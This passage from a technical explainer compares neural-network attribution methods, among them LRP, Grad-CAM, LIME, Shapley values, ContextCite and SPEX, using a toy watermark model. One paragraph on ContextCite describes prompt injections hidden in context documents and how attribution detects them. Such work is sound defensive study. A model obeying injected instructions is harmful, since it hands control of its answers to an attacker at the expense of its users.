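Dropping negative signals gives cleaner pictures but can lose evidence that supports the class. In the watermark model, h lowers the score, and the animal raises the score by reducing h. The signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, so both methods discard it and assign zero to c and w, even at (0.3, 0.3), which is well below the cap and where the plain gradients are (1, 1).

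Guided backpropagation and LRP-αβ can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. The same function can be written as ReLU(c+w) − ReLU(c+w−1), which changes the guided backpropagation result at (1,1) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The LRP-αβ result with α = 1 and β = 0 changes from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2). Gradients and IG do not change, since they depend only on the function.

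On photographs, guided backpropagation draws crisp outlines of objects, which look like good explanations. Nie and colleagues (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, show that both methods are partly reconstructing the image. They begin with a three-layer convolutional network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and then extend the analysis to more realistic networks. A simplified calculation conveys the idea. If a filter w has random Gaussian weights, the average of all filters that fire on an image patch x is

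E[w | w·x > 0] = √(2/π) · x/‖x‖

which is a scaled copy of the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that fired, with positive weights only, so the sum resembles the patch whichever class the user chose. In a plain gradient the weights have both signs and largely cancel. Nie and colleagues attribute the readable pictures to the backward ReLU together with the local connections of convolutional networks, and find that deconvolution also needs max-pooling to recover the image.

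*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt et al., 2019) analyses a related problem, in which the map stops depending on the later layers. Each backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix. If a rule allows only positive entries, the product of many such matrices tends towards a matrix that maps every starting distribution of relevance to the same direction. Suppose that each of two units keeps 60% of its relevance at every step and passes 40% to the other. After three steps, relevance that starts entirely on the first unit is split 0.504 to 0.496, and relevance that starts entirely on the second is split 0.496 to 0.504. If the two units represented two classes, their maps would look the same.

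DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because negative weights let its positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, the method converged as their theory predicted. Favouring positive contributions makes LRP maps less noisy in convolutional layers, but it therefore also has a drawback. A purely positive rule can highlight a watermark because early filters respond to its edges, even if the class score does not depend on it. Randomisation tests, which replace trained weights with random ones, showed the same insensitivity in guided backpropagation.

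### Grad-CAM and its successors

Grad-CAM gives each feature map of the last convolutional layer one weight, the average gradient of the class score over the cells of the map, and adds up the weighted maps:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵤᵥ ∂f/∂Aₖ(u,v)

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Aₖ is the k-th feature map, u and v give a cell's position, and Z is the number of cells. The final ReLU removes locations that count against the class. The values do not add up to the score, so the map shows where the evidence is but not how much each location contributed to the score.

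For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid has 14 by 14 cells in VGG16 and 7 by 7 in ResNet-50, so each cell covers a square 16 or 32 pixels wide. Software enlarges the grid smoothly, which hides how coarse it is. The map can show a watermark in an empty corner, but a watermark beside the animal may merge with the animal's highlighted area. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the map by the output of guided backpropagation to add finer detail. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it therefore inherits the problems caused by discarding negative signals.

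Saturation can also make a Grad-CAM map blank. Suppose one feature map responds to the animal (c) and another to the watermark (w), and the remaining layers compute min(1, c+w). At c = w = 1, the gradients are 0, so both maps get a weight of 0. In ResNet-50, this saturation cannot happen after the last feature maps, because only an average and a linear layer follow them.

Score-CAM weights feature maps without using gradients. It enlarges each map to the size of the photograph, uses it as a mask, and weights the map by the model's score for the masked photograph. In the watermark example, the animal alone and the watermark alone both score 1, so the two maps get equal weight and the heatmap highlights both. The method needs one forward pass per map, or 512 for VGG16, and the masked photographs are off-manifold inputs.

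Other successors keep the gradients but use them differently. Grad-CAM++ gives more weight to cells with positive gradients, so that a small second object still shows up alongside a large one. LayerCAM gives every cell its own weight, which makes the finer grids of earlier layers usable. Opti-CAM searches for the combination of feature maps whose mask keeps the class score highest.

### What changes with transformers

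For each position (an image patch or a piece of a word), a transformer computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. It multiplies queries by keys and passes the products through a softmax, which turns them into positive attention weights that sum to 1. Each position then receives the sum of the values, weighted by these attention weights.

An attention weight does not measure a patch's share of the score, since a patch with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if its value is zero. The weights are still appealing as attributions because the model computes them anyway. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that very different attention weights could often produce nearly the same prediction in text classifiers. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a second explanation does not invalidate the first, and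 that attention weights cannot be swapped freely because they are trained together with the rest of the model. Both papers leave room for using attention as a clue.

LRP faces three obstacles in this architecture:

- **Products.** For the earlier model f = x₁x₂ at (1,1), gradient times input gives each factor 1, a total of 2 for a score of 1.
- **Softmax.** Even if all its inputs are 0, a softmax over four patches gives each a weight of 1/4, so part of its output comes from no input.
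- **Normalisation.** Transformers rescale the features at each position by their mean and spread. Doubling every feature leaves the result unchanged, so gradient times input sums to 0 across the step and the relevance disappears.

One remedy is to hold the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed at their observed values and send relevance only through the values, which makes the layer linear and restores conservation of relevance. However, the resulting map cannot show why a patch received attention. For example, a watermark that affected the score only by directing attention to the animal would receive no relevance.

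AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also passes relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. It splits the relevance of a product equally between the two factors. It replaces the softmax with a linear approximation at the actual input and passes relevance through the normalisation step unchanged.

### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026) describes gradients and LRP as two versions of one game. A path starts at the output and moves back through the network. At each unit, the current player either stops or moves to one of the unit's inputs. If the connection has a negative weight, the turn passes to the opponent. A pixel's attribution is the weight of the paths that reach it on the first player's turn minus the weight of those that reach it on the opponent's. One version reproduces the gradient exactly, and another, the Routing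 Game, reproduces LRP-αβ on ReLU networks.

The game also has settings that the older rules lack. Lowering a temperature τ makes paths favour the largest contributions more strongly. At τ = 1, the method is ordinary LRP, and positive contributions of 2 and 1 get shares of 0.67 and 0.33. At τ = 0.4, the shares are about 0.85 and 0.15. Another setting steers paths away from patches whose attention is sensitive to noise.

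The main comparison used a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 565 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. Localisation measures how much of the attribution falls inside the outline. Pixel flipping removes the highest-ranked pixels and tracks the score, so lower values suggest greater faithfulness. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map after a small change in the input, and lower values mean greater attribution stability. These are the results with each method's settings chosen for localisation:

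| Method | Localisation | Pixel flipping (first 20%) | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Routing Game, τ = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The tuned game had the best localisation, including on VGG16 and, narrowly, ResNet-50. AttnLRP did better on pixel flipping, and choosing the game's settings for faithfulness narrowed the gap but did not close it (6.78 against 6.43). Tuning also made the game's maps far less stable.

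High localisation is a doubtful goal for finding spurious features because, like the visual standard used for SmoothGrad, it penalises a map that correctly highlights a watermark. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that sharper routing can remove evidence that the network used outside the object's outline. The better pixel-flipping results of AttnLRP and LRP-γ are therefore more relevant to robustness work than localisation scores.

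## Methods that remove parts of the input: occlusion, surrogate models and Shapley values

Gradient and relevance methods need access to a network's weights. Most removal methods only need to run the model, so they work on decision trees as well as neural networks, and on commercial models whose weights are secret. Each removal requires running the model again, so these methods can be much slower than a backward pass.

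Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 existing methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model output to measure, and how to summarise the results of many removals. The options for each choice can be combined freely, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

Write v(S) for the watched output when only the features in the set S are present. For the watermark model, f(c,w) = min(1, c+w) at the input (1,1), setting removed features to 0 gives four values:

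v(neither) = 0, v(c) = 1, v(w) = 1, v(both) = 1

The methods in the table summarise these four numbers differently.

| Method | Usual way to remove a feature | Summary | Cost | Result for (c,w) when removal means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros or grey | Drop in output when one feature goes | One run per feature, plus one | (0, 0) |
| RISE | Zeros | Average output over random masks that keep the feature | One run per mask | (1, 1) |
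| Learned mask | Blur | Smallest region whose removal lowers the output | One forward and one backward pass per search step | Both features or neither, depending on a penalty |
| LIME | Grey, for images | Coefficients of a fitted linear model | One run per mask | (1/2, 1/2) if all masks count equally |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other examples | Coefficients of a linear model with special weights | Masks times examples | (1/2, 1/2) |

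Most methods explain the class score or the probability of one class. LossSHAP, a variant of SHAP, explains the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, so it requires the true label. The choice changes the attribution for a stamped empty landscape, (0,1), which the watermark model wrongly gives a score of 1. Attributing the score gives the watermark +1 because it raised the score. If v is minus the squared error, adding the watermark lowers v from 0 to −1, so the watermark gets −1, which shows directly that it caused the mistake.

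### Occlusion and random masks

Occlusion covers one patch of the photograph, runs the model, records the drop in the score, and moves on to the next patch:

aᵢ = v(all features) − v(all features except i)

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the map takes 197 runs, including one on the intact photograph. Covering one pixel at a time would take more than 50,000 runs.

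Covert and colleagues warn that groups of correlated features can all get attributions near zero even though they matter a great deal together, as happens when occlusion is applied to the watermark model. A larger patch that covers both the animal and the watermark gets 1, so the map depends on the size of the patch. The opposite error occurs in the earlier model f = x₁x₂ at (1,1), where removing either feature reduces the score from 1 to 0. Occlusion then gives each feature 1, for a total of 2. These attributions are correct only as measures of what happens when a single patch or feature is removed.

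RISE covers many places at once, using random masks that each keep a feature with probability one half. It gives each feature the model's average score over the masks that kept it. The watermark and the animal both get 1, but a patch of sky that the model ignores still gets 3/4, because only one mask in four removes both the animal and the watermark. A RISE value therefore means little until it is compared with the values of other features.

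Those differences follow the Banzhaf value from game theory, which is the average output with a feature minus the average output without it. The RISE value equals the average output over all masks plus half the Banzhaf value, which gives 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 for the animal and 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 for the sky. RISE therefore ranks features in the same order as the Banzhaf value when each feature has an even chance of being kept.

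An exact calculation for d features needs all 2^d possible masks. RISE instead samples masks at random, and its error falls with the inverse square root of the number sampled. If scores vary between masks with a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging over a thousand masks gives each feature's average score to within about 0.013, and using four thousand halves that error.

### Learned masks

Some methods search for one good mask. Meaningful Perturbations, from 2017, blurs parts of the image and looks for a small region S whose removal lowers the score:

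minimise v(all features except S) + λ · |S|

Here |S| is the size of the region and λ sets the penalty for enlarging it. In the watermark model, the objective to be minimized is 1 if nothing is removed, 1 + λ if one feature is removed, and 2λ if both are removed. The best mask therefore contains both the animal and the watermark if λ is below 1/2, and is empty if λ is above 1/2.

Extremal Perturbations, a later method, instead looks for the k features that keep the score highest by themselves. With k = 1, the animal and the watermark are equally good solutions, so a mask that shows only the animal would be correct but would not reveal the watermark. Covert and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of methods that select a subset, since they may pick one of several correlated features and leave out the rest.

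An image has too many subsets to try them all, so these methods let each mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and improve the mask by gradient steps. They need the model's gradients, so saturation can affect them too. In the watermark model, if the search starts from the intact photograph, the score's gradient is 0 and the penalty on size keeps the mask empty. Other methods train a second network to produce masks. The training takes a lot of computation, but each explanation then takes a single forward pass.

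### LIME

LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the behaviour of the complicated one around a single input. For a photograph it proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into regions of similar colour.
2. Make many copies with random regions greyed out, and run the model on each.
3. Give copies that resemble the original more weight.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the list of visible regions, usually with a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero.

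The coefficients are the attributions. Apart from the penalty, step 4 chooses b₀ to b_d to minimise

Σ_S π(S) · (b₀ + Σᵢ∈S bᵢ − v(S))²

where π(S) is the weight of the mask that keeps S. With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit to the four values of the watermark model is 1/4 + c/2 + w/2. Each feature gets 1/2, and the intercept is 1/4. The surrogate predicts 5/4 for the full photograph, although the true score is 1.

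The two coefficients add up to 1, as completeness requires, but the method does not guarantee this. If a third feature could also produce the full score, giving f = min(1, c+w+z), an equally weighted fit would assign 1/4 to each feature, for a total of 3/4. Covert and colleagues show that an equally weighted fit always yields the Banzhaf values.

Weighting masks by their closeness to the full photograph also changes LIME's result. If a mask's weight is multiplied by r for every removed feature, each feature of the watermark model gets a score of r/(1+r), which is 1/3 when r = 1/2. A smaller r makes the explanation more local. As r approaches 0, only the full photograph and the masks with one feature missing influence the result, and LIME's scores approach those of occlusion, (0, 0), so a user who makes the explanation more local can remove the watermark from it.

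Random sampling adds noise, so two runs of LIME on the same photograph can produce different numbers. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists several variants, including S-LIME and BayLIME, which differ from the original mainly in how they stabilise the sampling.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, which studies how players should share what they earn together. Here the players are the features, and the amount a group S earns is v(S). One adds the features in some order and credits each with the change it causes, then averages over all orders. For d features this gives

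φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The watermark model has only two orders. If the animal comes first it gets 1 and the watermark 0, and the other order reverses the credit. The averages are (1/2, 1/2).

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to v(all features) − v(none). This is completeness.
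- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set get the same attribution.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if a model's output is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

The axioms apply to the value function v, not to the model. Given v, they fix how credit is divided among the features, but they don't specify how to remove a feature. That choice can determine whether a feature the model doesn't use counts as a dummy.

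Deng and colleagues write occlusion, Shapley values and Banzhaf values as one formula, a weighted sum of the changes a feature causes when it joins different sets of other features. Occlusion puts all the weight on the change when the feature joins last. The Banzhaf value weights all sets equally. It violates efficiency, but merging two features gives the merged feature the sum of their values. Covert and colleagues think the better choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values may depend on the use, though they find that the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation overall.

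An exact calculation for 20 features needs more than a million values of v. KernelSHAP avoids this by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, with the weights

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d,|S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d,|S|) is the number of sets of that size. With all masks included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, so the fit has to pass through both, which guarantees efficiency. Among ten features, a mask that keeps one feature has a weight of 0.1 and a mask that keeps five has 0.0014, about a seventieth as much. In practice KernelSHAP samples the masks. It also fills the removed features with values from other examples and averages the outputs, so 1,000 masks and 100 examples take 100,000 runs.

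TreeSHAP is much faster because it uses the structure of the decision trees to compute Shapley values in polynomial time. In one version, when a branching point tests a removed feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages their outputs, weighting each by the number of examples in the data that took that branch.

### Interventional or conditional removal

Suppose a model computes f = c and ignores the watermark. In the data, the animal and the watermark always occur together, in half of the photographs. How much attribution should the watermark get at the input (1,1)?

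Interventional removal replaces a missing feature without regard to the others. With a baseline of 0, the watermark never changes the output, and the Shapley values are (1, 0). Conditional removal takes the average prediction over all examples that match the features still present:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | the features in S have their observed values ]

With nothing known, the average prediction is 1/2. Once the watermark is known to be present, the animal must be present too, so the average rises to 1. The watermark therefore adds 1/2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 1/4. The animal also gets 1/4. The two values sum to 1/2 because the conditional calculation starts from the average score of 1/2 instead of 0. If interventional removal also starts from the data average, it gives the animal 1/2 and the watermark still gets 0.

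Sarpong and Commey point out that the two kinds of removal agree in general only if the features are independent. The example can be extended to two other models that make the same predictions on this data:

| Model | Interventional, baseline 0 | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| f = c | (1, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| f = w | (0, 1) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| f = min(1, c+w) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |

Covert and colleagues defend the conditional version. A classifier estimates the probability of a label given all the features, so they argue that its prediction from some of the features should be the probability of the label given only those. They prove that only conditional averaging keeps all these partial predictions consistent with one another and with the distribution of the data. The attributions then measure how much information each feature carries about the prediction, and in the example the watermark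 is as informative as the animal.

On this view, the watermark's 1/4 is a useful warning that the predictions vary with the watermark in the data. Covert and colleagues mention detecting bias from sensitive attributes as an application. For example, a lender might delete ethnicity from its model but keep postcodes that reveal it. If the analyst adds ethnicity to the data, conditional attributions could assign it a share of the decision even though the model never receives it as an input.

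Defenders of interventional removal want to know what the model computes. Janzing and colleagues (2019) argued for it on causal grounds, since it measures the effect of changing one input and leaving the rest alone. In their view, the 1/4 wrongly suggests that the model uses the watermark. A model that computes f = c would correctly give a stamped empty landscape a score of 0, and retraining it to ignore the watermark would achieve nothing. Covert and colleagues accept that conditional attributions can make unused features look important, and that other removal methods may be preferable for studying the model's mechanism.

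Interventional attributions are more useful for assessing robustness under data shift. The three models in the table behave identically on the old archive but differently on one with stamped landscapes. Interventional attributions can distinguish the models because they use the predictions for all four inputs, whereas conditional attributions, however accurately estimated, depend only on the predictions for (0,0) and (1,1) and miss the differences at (1,0) and (0,1).

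### Inputs unlike the data

A network's output on off-manifold inputs such as these two may be erratic, and an attribution that relies on it may describe behaviour that never occurs in use. This objection is stronger for the photograph with a third of its area covered by grey squares, which is unlikely to turn up anywhere. The unstamped photograph of the animal is a fair test because, although it is unlike the training data, it would be normal in another archive.

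The grey square can also affect the network's score directly. Suppose a network lowers its score by 0.2 whenever it detects a grey square, whatever is underneath. Occlusion would then give 0.2 to every irrelevant patch of sky, and the watermark and the animal would each get 0.2 because of the square's effect. This bias from missing pixels becomes more complicated when a method covers many places at once, as RISE and LIME do.

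Other ways of removing pixels have their own problems. A black patch may look like a real dark object. Blurring leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains visible, as Covert and colleagues note. Some methods use a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. Agarwal and Nguyen tried this in 2019 with occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbations, and the results improved on many metrics.

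Filling a removed region with realistic content can hide the reliance on spurious features that robustness researchers look for. If every photograph of the animal in the training data has a watermark, a good generative model will restore the watermark when it fills the empty corner. The classifier's score then stays at 1, so occlusion gives the watermark 0 even if the classifier is f = w and uses nothing else. A surrogate trained to predict the original model's output from partly hidden inputs has the same problem, because it learns the average output given the visible parts.

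Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, take the objection to off-manifold inputs furthest. They define a valid attribution as one built from an unmodified dataset, which rules out LIME and the usual sampling versions of SHAP. Some variants of LIME meet this definition, such as DLIME, which fits its linear model to real examples near the input. In the watermark data, however, the only real examples are (0,0) and (1,1), and any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit them equally well, so real examples cannot determine the coefficients.

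Li and Ting's own method, DFAX, doesn't change any inputs. It takes the classifier's predictions for a dataset and compares how common a feature's value is in the predicted class with how common it is in all other classes:

score of feature i = density of xᵢ in the predicted class − density of xᵢ in the other classes

DFAX estimates the densities by smoothing over the examples. On ten datasets of tables, text and images, it usually did better than five other methods in tests that mask or restore features in order of attribution. In one test, Li and Ting kept only the 157 of 314 genes that DFAX ranked highest for each tissue sample and replaced the others with random values. The classifier repeated its original prediction for 95.6% of the samples, compared with 79.5% using DLIME's ranking. DFAX was also the fastest method on the three datasets they timed.

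These tests also feed the classifier modified inputs. Li and Ting reply that their definition restricts how one builds an explanation, not how one evaluates it. A more serious limitation for robustness work is that DFAX never tests what the classifier does when one of two features that usually occur together appears without the other. In the watermark data, every example in the predicted class has the watermark and no other example does, so the watermark gets the highest possible score even if the model ignores it. DFAX also scores each feature separately. If a class depended on whether exactly one of two features was present, and all four combinations were equally common, each feature would be equally common in both classes and score 0.

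Li and Ting acknowledge that LIME and sampled SHAP serve another purpose, understanding the model over the whole input space, but they consider its practical applications limited. One common application is predicting how a model will behave after the data change.

### Sentences in a language model's context

Removal is easier to defend in text, because a document with a few sentences missing is often still readable. A language model that answers questions usually receives a context, such as news articles or search results, along with the question. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) attributes a statement in the answer to sentences in that context. It looks for the sentences that caused the model to make the statement, whereas ordinary citations point to sentences that support it. A sentence that the model misreads can cause a false statement without supporting it.

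ContextCite deletes about half of the sentences at random and computes the probability that the model would still produce the original statement. It repeats this with other random deletions and fits a linear surrogate to the results, much as LIME does. The surrogate predicts the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), instead of the probability p, because a linear model can output values below 0 or above 1, which are not valid probabilities. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, and one of 0.9 becomes about 2.2. Each sentence's coefficient in the surrogate is its attribution.

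In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 deletions for a context of 98 sentences. An ordinary linear fit could not determine 98 coefficients from 32 results, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the statement by a factor of at least two, and they found few such sentences even in long contexts.

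ContextCite was tested on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries, with the models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With only 32 runs, it consistently matched or outperformed attributions based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and the removal of one sentence at a time. Using up to 256 runs could improve the results. Attention weights performed almost as well on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

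ContextCite can also detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's answer. Like the watermark, they influence the output without belonging to the task. In tests with handwritten and automatically optimised attacks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the injected text was the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A single injection is easier to detect because nothing else in the context has the same effect. If an attacker planted the same instruction twice, removing one copy at a time might have little effect. ContextCite's random deletions would sometimes remove both copies, so it could divide the credit between them.

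### Interactions in long inputs

A single number per feature cannot show how features interact. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", although the words are positive only in combination.

The same limitation appears in the watermark example. At (1,1) with a baseline of 0, the watermark model and the earlier product model, f = cw, both have Shapley values of (1/2, 1/2). Yet an empty landscape with the watermark scores 1 in the watermark model and 0 in the product model, so only the watermark model would misclassify it as the animal.

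SPEX adds terms for combinations of features. It describes the output for every mask m as a sum

f(m) = Σ_k (−1)^(m·k) · F(k)

Here mᵢ is 1 if feature i is visible and 0 if it is masked, k lists the features in a combination, and m·k counts how many of them are visible. F(k) is the size of the combination's effect. This is a Fourier transform, with masks in place of points in time. For the two models it gives:

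| Model | Constant | c | w | c and w together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, c+w) | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| cw | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |

The single-feature terms are negative because of the sign convention, and a value of −1/4 means showing the feature raises the output by 1/2 on average. Both models have the same single-feature terms but differ in the pair term, which is negative when the features can replace each other and positive when both are needed together. Leaving the pair term out of the first model gives exactly the equally weighted linear fit, which wrongly predicts 5/4 and explains two thirds of the variance over the four masks.

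Finding the important combinations is hard because there are so many. A thousand words form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, and earlier methods for interactions could handle only about 20 features. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter and that most of these contain fewer than five features. It then finds them in three steps:

1. It chooses masks whose results add up the F(k) values in 256 groups. If few of the values are large, many groups contain just one large value.
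2. It shifts the masks in a planned pattern. Each shift leaves the sign of a large value unchanged or reverses it, depending on which features belong to the combination. The sequence of signs works like a coded message that identifies those features, and an error-correcting code allows for noise.
3. It subtracts the combinations it has found, which can leave other groups with only one large value, and repeats the search.

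With the paper's settings, n features require about 3 · 256 · 5 · log n model runs. If the logarithm is base 2, a thousand features require about 38,000 runs, and doubling the number of features adds only 3,840. Even so, 38,000 runs is hundreds of times as many as ContextCite uses, although they can be done in parallel.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on questions that require facts from several articles, and on questions that involve counting or arithmetic. They measured how much of the variance in the model's output each surrogate explained on 10,000 new random masks per example. For long inputs, SPEX improved on methods without interactions by up to 20%. On shorter inputs, methods that list all interactions up to a certain size were competitive, but the computation they needed rose quickly. A second test removed the features that each method rated most influential. SPEX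 did about as well as methods that use pairs of features on the film reviews, and better than all others on questions with 32 to 63 features.

The variance test uses random masks, so a high score shows that the surrogate predicts the model well on text with many words missing, but not necessarily on normal text with small edits. The number of runs is the more immediate obstacle to everyday use, and *ProxySPEX* (2025) presents a successor designed to need fewer. The paper recommends such attributions as a first step before studying a network's internal circuits, because they identify which combinations of inputs a circuit has to account for.

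## How the methods are grouped, and why they disagree

Attribution methods have given the watermark scores of 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 for the same photograph and the same two-feature model. In a useful grouping, methods in the same group would agree, and methods in different groups would differ for an identifiable reason. Most common groupings serve other purposes and predict agreement poorly.

### Four groupings

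Grouping the methods by the access they need to the model is the most practical. An auditor who can only query a commercial model needs a method that works with queries alone, such as occlusion, RISE, LIME or KernelSHAP. But on the watermark model, f(c,w) = min(1, c+w) at the input (1,1), these methods give results ranging from 0 for occlusion to 1 for RISE.

Nielsen and colleagues' tutorial groups methods by operation, separating those that compute gradients from those that perturb the input. This grouping gives a good idea of how much computation a method needs. Deng and colleagues refine it into seven families, each with its own general formula. The two-way split is a poor guide to which methods agree, since gradient saliency and occlusion both give 0, and Integrated Gradients (IG) and Shapley values both give 1/2, although each pair combines a gradient method with a perturbation method.

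Sarpong and Commey group methods by five mathematical choices. Changing one choice at a time shows how much each matters:

| Choice | What it settles | Effect on the watermark's number |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the model outputs when features are missing | For the model f = c, Shapley values give 0 with interventional removal and 1/4 with conditional removal |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | IG gives 1/2 from an empty picture and 0 from an unstamped animal |
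| Path | In what order the features change | 1/2 on the straight line, 0 if the animal changes first |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count, and how much | LIME gives 1/2 with equal weights and 1/3 if each removal halves the weight |
| Conservation rule | How a layer hands relevance down | LRP gives 0 if the bias keeps its relevance and 1/2 if the inputs share it |

This grouping explains disagreements best, though its categories overlap. Even with the same value function and reference, occlusion can give a feature 0 while Shapley values give it 1/2, because the two methods weight the combinations of features differently. In this grouping, that difference has to count as part of the perturbation distribution.

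*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) groups explanations by the user's question, on two axes. The reference frame is pointwise ("why this class?") or contrastive ("why this class and not that one?"), and the granularity runs from single classes to broad groups of classes. Suppose a watermark adds 1 to the scores for "fox" and "wolf" and nothing to the score for "landscape". Attributing the difference between the fox and wolf scores gives the watermark 0, because its effects cancel, while attributing the difference between the fox and landscape scores gives it 1. Someone who only asks how the model tells foxes from wolves would miss this spurious feature.

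### When two methods give the same numbers

Some methods with different names perform the same calculation under certain conditions. In the table, each pair uses the same baseline.

| Methods | They coincide if |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 and gradient times input | ReLU is the only nonlinearity |
| LRP-0 and DeepLIFT (Rescale) | The baseline is 0, there are no biases, and activation functions return 0 for 0 |
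| Gradient times input and IG | The baseline is 0 and the model is a ReLU network without biases |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) and IG | The network has one hidden layer and a linear output |
| KernelSHAP and Shapley values | The fit includes every mask |
| LIME and Banzhaf values | The fit includes every mask, with equal weights and no penalty |
| IG and Shapley values | The model is a sum of products in which no feature has a power above 1 |
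| Grad-CAM and CAM | Only average pooling and a linear layer follow the feature maps (apart from scale and the final ReLU) |

The first two conditions come from Ancona and colleagues, who rewrote LRP, DeepLIFT, gradient times input and IG as a modified gradient multiplied by the change in the input. In a ReLU network without biases, all four methods give the same result from a zero baseline. Doubling the input doubles every activation, so the same units stay active all the way from the baseline to the input, and IG averages a constant gradient. In ReLU networks, the differences between these methods therefore come from biases. The watermark model needs a bias of 1 to produce its cap, and without the cap the methods' scores would not split into zeros and halves.

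For the first condition, Deng and colleagues require only ReLUs, whereas Sarpong and Commey also require a network without biases. For example, the single unit ReLU(x+1) outputs 3 at x = 2, where gradient times input is 2. If LRP counts the bias among the contributions, as Bach and colleagues' formula does, x gets two thirds of 3, which is also 2. If LRP leaves the bias out, x gets all 3, which no longer matches gradient times input. Deng and colleagues' weaker condition is therefore enough for the original formula.

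DeepLIFT and IG can differ once a network has two hidden layers. Suppose the model detects the animal only when more than half of it is in view, so that the score is min(1, ReLU(2c−1) + ReLU(w)). At (1,1), DeepLIFT still gives (1/2, 1/2), because it compares only the baseline and the input. IG gives (1/3, 2/3), because the watermark starts to raise the score earlier on the line between them than the animal does. Sarpong and Commey accordingly limit the equivalence of the two methods to small changes in the input.

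Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, unify eight methods differently, by treating each as fitting a linear model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion match the network's outputs on masked inputs, while gradient methods match its slopes. The slope that minimises squared error across a neighbourhood is the average of the slopes there. This average is the gradient if the neighbourhood is the input alone, and SmoothGrad if it consists of noisy copies of the input. For IG with a black baseline, the neighbourhood consists of dimmed copies of the input, and the slopes measure the effect of dimming each feature.

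They also prove that no method fits best in every neighbourhood. In the watermark model, for example, the best linear model close to (1,1) is flat, so it cannot predict the score of 0 for an empty picture.

A third unification, which Deng and colleagues review, covers 14 methods. It uses a Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of powers and products of its inputs, to split the score into effects of single features and effects of combinations:

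f(x) = f(x′) + Σⱼ φ(j) + Σ_S I(S)

Here φ(j) is what feature j adds by itself, and I(S) is the extra effect of the features in S acting together. The watermark model has a kink, but switching its features on and off still gives both kinds of effect. The animal alone adds 1, and so does the watermark. The full score is 1 rather than 2, so their interaction is −1.

Each method gives a feature its own effect plus some share of the interaction. Occlusion gives each feature the whole interaction, while Shapley values give each feature half. When two features each have a single effect of 1 and their interaction is −1, occlusion gives each feature 1 − 1 = 0 and Shapley values give each 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. For the product model f = x₁x₂ at (1,1), the single effects are 0 and the interaction is +1, so occlusion gives each feature 1 and Shapley values again give each 1/2.

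Comparing a feature's occlusion score with its Shapley value from the same baseline can therefore reveal interactions that neither method shows alone. If the occlusion score is lower, other features can partly replace this one. If it is higher, the feature needs others to have its full effect. With many features, interactions of opposite signs can cancel, so equal scores do not prove that there are no interactions.

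### What the axioms settle

Researchers often compare methods by axioms, the properties that an attribution should have. These include completeness, sensitivity, symmetry and the dummy property (a feature that never affects the output gets an attribution of 0), all mentioned earlier. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

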